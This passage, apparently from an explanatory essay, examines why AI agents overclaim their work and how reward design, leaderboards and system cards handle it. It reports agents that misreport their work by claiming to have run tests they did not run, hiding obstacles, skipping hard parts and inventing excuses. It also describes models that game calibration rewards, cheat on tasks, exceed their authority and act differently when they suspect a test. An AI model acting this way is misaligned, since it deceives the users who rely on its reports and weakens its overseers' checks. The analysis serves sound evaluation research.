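The released o3 drew attention in 2025 for describing actions that it had not taken, such as running code. OpenAI's post on reward-seeking doesn't discuss those claims. The company's closest explanation is a general one in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes scheming as an expected result of training models to trade off competing objectives. It defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. An agent whose training rewards both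 finished work and honesty faces such a trade-off when the staging server is down. But an agent can falsely claim to have run a test without having a secret agenda, so this explanation may not apply.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt offers the more specific hypothesis that agents have learned to seek apparent success, making work look well done, sometimes at the expense of doing it well. The proposed cause is RL on tasks that graders find hard to check. A grader may deduct points for a clumsy attempt at the hardest part of a task, but may not notice if the agent skips that part without mentioning it. On this view, the agent has a loose collection of habits that earned reward in training, rather than a single goal of looking successful.

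Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the job was done, even though the script had failed with error messages. In another, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the agent described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility.

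In these accounts, the parts that agents skipped were usually the harder ones, where success was difficult to check, and agents almost never volunteered that they might have done a job badly. Both patterns fit the hypothesis well. Greenblatt acknowledges that this evidence comes from one person's unusually demanding use and includes a good deal of guesswork. The models are also no longer current, though the later Claude models in OverclaimBench still claimed to have done complete reviews when they hadn't.

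Several rival explanations need no reward for false reports:

| Explanation | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Agents often admit the gap as soon as someone asks, as a careless person might after a second look | The errors nearly always make the work look better than it is |
| Lost context | Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window filled up, and the problem came later in Opus 4.6, which has a window five times as large | Opus 4.6 often stopped with 30 to 50% of its window unused, and agents overclaimed in OverclaimBench although the files fit |
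| Imitation of human reports | Models were overconfident before any RL on correctness, as the untrained models in the RLCR experiments were | It doesn't explain why o3 became more sensitive to its grader during RL |

Greenblatt treats the immediate admissions as a sign that the agent may have known all along that the work was incomplete. That is possible, but an agent that had not checked would give the same answer, because it could tell from the question what to look for.

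Lost context and training incentives may also work together. Greenblatt suggests that some training systems cut off runs that exceeded the context limit, or penalized long ones, and so taught agents to finish early. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 sometimes blamed time constraints that didn't exist. An agent that had only forgotten part of the task wouldn't need such an excuse, although it might invent one to explain an omission it had just discovered.

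Imitation seems the most underrated of the rival explanations. If models picked up a confident tone from human writing, RL could preserve the habit by never penalizing it, as correctness-only training did with overconfidence. In that case, better grading would still help, but training on current scores would be leaving an existing habit uncorrected rather than teaching agents to mislead.

The hypothesis that training rewards apparent success probably explains part of the behavior, though how much is unknown. It accounts for both the direction of the errors and their concentration in work that is hard to check.

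### Paying for abstention

Whatever the cause, developers can change the reward, most simply by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. Training methods such as TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use three levels of reward, with the highest for a correct answer, the next for abstaining and the lowest for a wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues tested a version that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, again with the 7-billion-parameter model and short questions. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, the same as with RLCR. Calibration error was 0.31, only slightly lower than the 0.37 from rewarding correctness alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers told the model never to abstain when they measured its confidence. But the result is still to be expected, because a fixed reward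 of 0.5 for abstaining teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

Rewarding abstention works better when the goal is only to restore refusals. Song and colleagues, cited by Bottman and Oblomkov, found that RL made models less likely to decline math problems that had no answer. Adding such problems to the training set and rewarding refusal only on those brought the refusals back.

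Models may learn to abstain too much. In Reinforced Hesitation, abstention was temporarily excessive under one penalty for wrong answers and universal under a harsher one. This may be because a model that starts abstaining early stops practicing, so it never becomes accurate enough to score better by answering.

Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend starting training with a generous reward and reducing it later. They tested this on harder logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honesty and ended at 20% to 47%. When they first trained the model with a reward only for verified answers, its success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.77. After they switched to the less generous reward, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The general rule is to measure the current model's success rate and reduce the reward only once pr/b would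 stay above 1.

### Stated confidence, and how models exploit it

Developers can also train a model on stated confidence targets, using an open rubric's threshold penalties as the reward. A proper scoring rule amounts to a mixture of such penalties, so developers can also reward a stated probability using a mixture they choose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rewards for any mixture.

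The developer gives each threshold t a weight, w(t). If the model states confidence c, a correct answer earns the integral of w(t) from 0 to c, and a wrong one loses the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t) over the same range. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these come to 2c − c² and c², which exactly match the rewards in RLCR. By choosing the weights, the developer therefore decides which users matter most. Putting more weight on high thresholds protects the users for whom an error does the most harm.

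Confidence rewards create a new way to cheat, because a model can make its confidence accurate by giving worse answers. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero.

Adding a reward for correctness prevents this only if that reward is large enough. Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty, so that a correct answer given with confidence c earned 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one −2c². An honest model sets c to p, its chance of being right, so its expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. If it has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

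They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed. The table gives its accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the double penalty, the model gave up on questions it might have answered, and the relative loss was greatest on the hard ones. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is honest in a sense because the stated confidence is right, but the model was no longer attempting the question. Accuracy fell almost to zero at every difficulty level on one set of math problems, while the same reward did no visible harm on another. A developer who tests a reward on a single dataset could therefore easily miss the problem.

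A reward rules out this exploit only if the expected reward for an honest report never falls as the chance of success rises. A Brier penalty multiplied by k meets this condition only if k is at most 1. The logarithmic score fails it unless the developer caps the loss for extreme confidence reports or limits the range of confidence that the model can state. In a guessing game designed to expose the flaw, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time. On HotpotQA, a model trained with that score still answered 59.5% of questions correctly.

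All of these models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and a program or a judge could check their short answers immediately. An agent is rewarded after hours of work, and most of the claims in its report aren't probabilities. One result suggests how to adapt the method. Damani and colleagues started from a model already trained for accuracy and applied the calibration reward only to the text in which it assessed and stated its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error fell to 0.08. Because the calibration reward wasn't applied to the answers, it could no longer train the model to answer badly.

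A developer could likewise apply a reward for honest reporting only to the agent's final report, and use the task reward to train the work itself. This resembles OpenAI's confession training, except that the honesty reward would apply to the message the user reads. The agent would then have less opportunity to learn to avoid work because unattempted work is easier to report honestly.

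## What leaderboards reward and what AI companies publish

A developer that trains an agent to report uncertainty honestly may lose customers. Public rankings are the easiest way to compare models, and most are based on accuracy, so a model that declines tasks it is unsure about ranks below one that guesses. Declining may lower its score by only a few points, but the leading models are often separated by a similar margin.

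In November 2026, the top four scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, were 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reported these scores in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). If a safeguard against wrong answers lowered Astra's score by three points, the model would drop from second place to a tie for third. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA lowered the accuracy of four models by between 3 and 13 points.

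Developers care about much smaller differences. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI raised a coding score for GPT-6 Astra from 57.7% to 57.9% in later versions of its launch post. The new figure matches the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The best rival listed there scored 55.8%, so the model would have come first with either figure.

Companies also choose which comparisons to highlight. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it announced a score of 78.3% on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, against 72.8% for Fable 5.2. According to 极客公园, OpenAI explained in a footnote that the comparison left out nine tasks on which Fable had used a backup model. OpenAI included Gemini 4 Carbon's 77.4% in a chart but didn't mention it in the text.

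Developers face pressures other than rankings. Entrepreneur Matt Shumer called GPT-6.2 Astra basically unusable eight minutes after its release, although it ranked second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes user feedback as mostly negative and the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, after tests in which the model exceeded its authority and misreported its work. Complaints are likely to correct bad communication sooner than false reports, because users notice a confusing message at once but may never find out that an agent didn't run a test.

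### Why developers wait for each other

Suppose two developers have models that score 62 and 60, and a safeguard would halve each model's wrong answers but lower its score by three points. If only the leader adopts it, the leader falls to 59 and loses first place. If both adopt it, the scores are 59 and 57, the order stays the same, and both developers' users see fewer errors. But the second developer could then drop the safeguard, return to 60 and take the lead, so a voluntary agreement won't hold if the two care only about rank.

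Changing the scoring removes that temptation because the change applies to every entrant at once. Benchmark authors can make the change by deciding what earns credit. Leaderboard hosts can often make it faster. A host that has kept separate counts of right, wrong and missing answers can penalize wrong answers in old results without rerunning any model.

Buyers can also act without waiting for a new ranking. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from the team behind the HAL agent leaderboard, advises organizations to set minimum levels of reliability before they deploy an agent, and to set higher ones when the agent works alone than when a person reviews its output. The company with the broken payment export could require a low rate of false reports from an agent that deploys its own fixes, and accept a higher rate from one whose code a colleague always tests.

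Leaderboard hosts seem best placed to start, since a single buyer has little influence and a single developer puts itself at a disadvantage by moving first. But hosts risk having developers ignore a leaderboard that makes their models look bad and quote another one. This is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the benchmarks that developers already quote. They expect even a good separate hallucination test to be outweighed by the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

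### When only first place counts

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting an honest probability. But a developer may care more about topping a leaderboard, and overstating confidence can improve the chance of that while making the expected score worse.

Suppose 21 equally good agents each repair ten payment exports, and every fix has a 0.75 chance of working. Twenty of the agents report 75% confidence in every fix. The grader adds up each agent's Brier losses, and the lowest total wins. If the last agent is also honest, it has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of winning.

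If it claims certainty instead, it loses nothing on a fix that works and a full point on one that fails:

| Fixes that work | Chance of this result | Total loss when stating 75% | Total loss when claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.625 | 0 |
| 9 | 18.8% | 1.125 | 1 |
| 8 | 28.2% | 1.625 | 2 |
| 7 or fewer | 47.4% | 2.125 or more | 3 or more |

With ten working fixes, the boastful agent beats every honest rival. With nine, it wins only if no rival has ten, which has a 31% chance of happening. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 0.056 + 0.188 × 0.31, or about 11.5%. Claiming certainty more than doubles its chance of winning, but it also raises its average loss from 1.875 to 2.5 and puts it near the bottom almost half the time. A developer that advertises its wins but not its losses would still choose to have its agent claim certainty.

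Economists described this problem before anyone ranked language models. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to beat one another should typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Witkowski and colleagues, in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), designed a single-prize contest in which reporting honestly is the best strategy.

Their method holds a small lottery for each event, and the entrant who wins the most points takes the prize. Every entrant starts with an equal chance of winning the event's point. The organizer raises that chance if the entrant's proper score on the event is above the average of the others' scores, and lowers it if it is below. In the example, with scores of 1 minus the Brier loss, an honest agent has a 4.76% chance of each point and one that claims certainty has a 4.46% chance. Exaggeration now lowers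 the chance of every point, so it also lowers the chance of the prize, as long as the events' results are independent.

This lottery makes the result depend more on luck. Frongillo and colleagues showed in 2021 that, with n entrants, it needs on the order of n log n events to pick a nearly best forecaster reliably. They proposed drawing the winner at random, with odds that rise smoothly with each entrant's total score. That method needs far fewer events, and it keeps reports approximately honest because a small change in a score can't shift the odds much.

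It would be hard to persuade developers or readers to accept a leaderboard whose host drew the winner by lot. A more practical step is to use more tasks, which reduces the effect of luck. With 1,000 fixes instead of ten, an agent that claims certainty has almost no chance of winning, and the agent in the example does best by exaggerating its confidence by only two or three percentage points. Hosts can also list models with statistically similar scores as tied, so that a lucky run brings less publicity. Neither step helps if agents can raise their scores by failing on purpose and predicting it. These contests were designed for forecasts of outside events, such as elections, whereas an agent forecasts the results of its own work.

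### Where uncertainty appears today

Few current leaderboards have to worry about exaggerated probabilities, because few of them score probabilities at all.

HAL is one of the exceptions. Its task leaderboards rank agents by accuracy, but separate reliability pages measure predictability, which includes calibration and discrimination. Princeton University reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models. Discrimination, the ability to tell the tasks an agent will solve from those it won't, has improved on some benchmarks but got worse in some cases. So a buyer can trust an agent's average confidence more than before, but still can't rely on its confidence in individual results to choose which ones to check.

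The HAL team infers that developers have not yet made discrimination an explicit target. That is plausible, though discrimination may also be harder to train. A benchmark's own errors can also distort these measures, and predictability improved almost everywhere when the team dropped tasks with grading errors. If an agent is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence, but the answer key wrongly rejects one in ten of its correct results, its measured success rate is 81% and it looks overconfident by 9 points.

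AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, accounts for uncertainty in its headline score. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and "I don't know" leaves the score unchanged. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. This rate is easy to misread because a model can have a lower rate than another while giving more wrong answers. For example, a model that gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and leaves 20 blank has a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 40. A model that gets 30 right and 21 wrong and leaves 49 blank has a hallucination rate of 30% and a net score of 9.

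In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, up from 50% for its predecessor, while Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, according to 极客公园. Astra still placed two points above Carbon on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. If Artificial Analysis gave an additional 4% of the index's weight to avoiding hallucination, scored as 100 minus the hallucination rate, the two models would tie, and any greater weight would put Carbon ahead.

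Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration error beside accuracy, but others tend to leave it out when they quote the results. For example, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the model's score on the exam with tools as 57.2%, below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%, and includes no calibration figure for either.

Coding leaderboards usually report only how often agents succeed. SWE-bench ranks agents by the share of issues they resolve, and Terminal-Bench by the share of tasks they complete in a command-line environment. OpenAI's launch page gives one score per model for Terminal-Bench and other coding benchmarks, such as DeepSWE and FrontierCode, with no information about the agent's confidence or final report.

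| Leaderboard | Main ranking | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HAL task leaderboards | Accuracy | On separate reliability pages |
| AA-Omniscience | Right minus wrong answers | In the headline number |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Accuracy | Calibration error in a side column |
| SWE-bench | Share of issues resolved | None |
| Terminal-Bench | Share of tasks completed | None |

HAL measures whether an agent can predict its own success, and AA-Omniscience measures whether a model abstains when it doesn't know. But none of the five rankings depends on whether an agent's account of its work is true. The payment agent could write "fixed and tested" after every timeout without lowering its rank on any of them.

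### What developers measure themselves

The most direct published figures on overclaiming by new models come from system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a model's tests and risks.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses what Kalai and colleagues call a net score, which counts right and wrong answers the same way AA-Omniscience does. This is better than accuracy alone, but it covers answers to questions rather than agents' reports, and it treats every mistake as equally harmful. On agents' reports, Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 about unverified claims from subagents. A developer can add a check in response, but can't tell from the warning how often the problem occurs.

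OpenAI tests directly for false reports. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on deception in coding and on a broken search tool. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) both include a test of "blocker deception". A blocker is an obstacle such as a missing file, so the test is similar to the case of the unreachable staging server.

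The November results got worse on two tests. These are the figures that 极客公园 took from the card:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hid an obstacle, such as a missing file | 11.09% | 22.28% |
| Made up results when the search tool failed, without a product's added instructions | 7.58% | 23.00% |

GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released with GPT-6.2 Astra, hid obstacles in 24.08% of cases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites OpenAI's own summary, which describes both models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

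Astra scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, the same as its predecessor, even though it hid obstacles twice as often in OpenAI's test. A buyer who looked only at the index score would have concluded that nothing had changed.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. That agrees with what Guo and colleagues found when they told models to report anything unusual. The same model may therefore report less honestly in another company's software, and a developer who builds an agent through OpenAI's programming interface may have to write and test similar instructions.

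The models also often suspect that they are being tested. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning raised this suspicion in 85% of test runs. Mowshowitz argues that, as models get better at spotting tests, unchanged scores should count as a decline. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, then 22.28% understates how often it hides obstacles in real work. But the figure could also overstate the everyday rate, because every test run includes an obstacle and many real tasks have none.

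### Numbers without a denominator

OpenAI's September launch page also reports results of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal hallucination benchmark. This benchmark measures false claims about the model's own capabilities, such as which tools it can use, so the 4.2% doesn't conflict with the 50% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which tests facts about the world.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card provides "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell whether OpenAI greatly reduced the problem or tested too few examples to know. If the benchmark has 1,000 items, a standard 95% interval puts the improvement between about 6 and 10 percentage points. If it has 100, the interval runs from less than 1 point to about 15.

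The page also leaves the competitors' cells blank for this benchmark, though it fills them in for most of the capability tests. A private test of one company's models can show a change between versions, as the blocker test did, but buyers can't use it to choose between companies. The tests change from one card to the next, so readers can follow a trend only where a card gives the older model's result on the same test.

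Companies face the same incentive as their agents when they decide what to disclose. 极客公园 called OpenAI's November card unusually frank and then used its figures as evidence against the new models. A company that had never run a blocker test would have given reporters nothing comparable to quote. A company that measures overclaiming and publishes the result will look worse than one that doesn't, unless buyers treat a missing measurement as a bad sign.

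### Cheating is a different measure

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that compares companies. It measured how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates measure cheating, not overclaiming. An agent cheats in how it completes a task and overclaims in what it tells the user afterward. If the payment agent had rewritten the integration test so that it always passed, and then told the user so, it would have cheated but reported truthfully. If it had tried to repair the export without cheating and then written "fixed and tested", its report would still have been false.

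A model can have a low cheating rate and still report dishonestly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in the tracker, but it had become more likely to hide obstacles in OpenAI's tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning in its headline about settings where more is at stake. That is a fair reason to track cheating, but a buyer who wants to know whether to believe an agent's reports needs a separate test.

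### Open rubrics and the choice of penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose publishing open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks. Benchmark authors could keep their questions and answer keys and add a sentence or two stating the penalty for wrong answers. Setting the penalty to 0 still gives an ordinary accuracy score, so a developer can adopt the new version and keep reporting a number that buyers recognize.

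The main objection is that someone has to choose the other penalties, and that choice can determine which model ranks first, as the SimpleQA results without the safeguard show. The table's first and last rows are the published scores under closed rubrics, and the middle row is calculated from them.

| Penalty per error | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
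| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last with a penalty of half a point and second with a penalty of a full point. The researchers ran the models at their default settings and warn against treating the experiment as a controlled comparison, but a controlled comparison would use the same arithmetic. Every developer would have a reason to argue for the penalty that suits its model. Scoring by accuracy amounts to setting the penalty at 0, which few users of a payment system would pick.

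Publishing results for several penalties makes the choice of penalty less arbitrary but costs more. Kalai and colleagues used four, which means running every task four times. That is cheap for trivia questions but expensive for agents. 极客公园 reports that the average Intelligence Index task costs $4 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $26.54 with Claude Fable 5.2. At the higher price, one pass through 500 tasks costs about $13,000 and four passes about $53,000. A host could save most of this by running each task once, asking the agent for the probability that its result is correct, and calculating which results it would have submitted at each penalty.

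Developers could also train a model to be careful only when it sees a rubric. It would then score well on the open-rubric version of a benchmark but keep guessing for users, who seldom state a penalty. To catch this, a host could mix in questions with a hidden penalty.

Error penalties don't reward an agent for adding a caveat to the work it delivers, so a leaderboard also needs a score that depends on what the agent reports about that work.

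### A second column

A leaderboard could show the share of tasks completed in one column and the rate of false reports in the next. Of the reforms under discussion, this is the easiest to introduce because it leaves the existing ranking unchanged. That is also a weakness, because readers sort by the first column and companies can quote it without the second, as OpenAI did with Humanity's Last Exam.

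The completion rate and the false-report rate also have to come from the same runs. OpenAI describes its launch scores for GPT-6 Astra as "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it ran the model with different amounts of reasoning and published the best result for each benchmark. A developer that reported both rates this way could take each from a different setting and advertise a combination that no user can get.

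A stronger version makes honest reporting a condition of entry. A host might rank only agents with false reports in at most 5% of runs. Developers then can't ignore the second column, but they have no reason to improve once they have passed, and some agents that exceed the limit will pass by chance. On 100 tasks, an agent whose true rate is 8% would pass almost one time in five. If its developer can submit five slightly different versions, at least one is more likely than not to pass. To prevent this, a host would have to use more tasks or limit the number of entries.

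The grader can also be wrong. Hidden tests return the same verdict every time, but anyone measuring false reports at scale will probably use an LLM judge, which may not. A developer that drops on a leaderboard because the judge wrongly flagged a report as false will want to see the evidence.

### Published transcripts

If hosts published the transcript of every run, outsiders could check both the agent's report and the grader's verdict. Advani has already used tau2-bench's public runs to count false successes without running any agents.

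Publishing transcripts also has drawbacks. They contain solutions that later models may learn from, so a benchmark will stop being useful sooner if its host publishes everything. Companies worry that rivals will use their models' output to train cheaper copies. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the GPT-6.2 card lists stronger protection against this kind of unauthorized copying among its highlights. Hosts of benchmarks built on real customers' work would also have to protect private data.

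Most of these objections are weaker against partial publication. To find out whether the payment agent ran the integration test, an auditor needs the agent's commands, their output and the final report, but not its private reasoning, which companies most want to protect. A host could give those records to a few auditors immediately and release them to everyone when it retires the tasks. It should also keep the records of failed and abandoned runs, because a developer that can choose which transcripts to submit will send those in which its agent told the truth.
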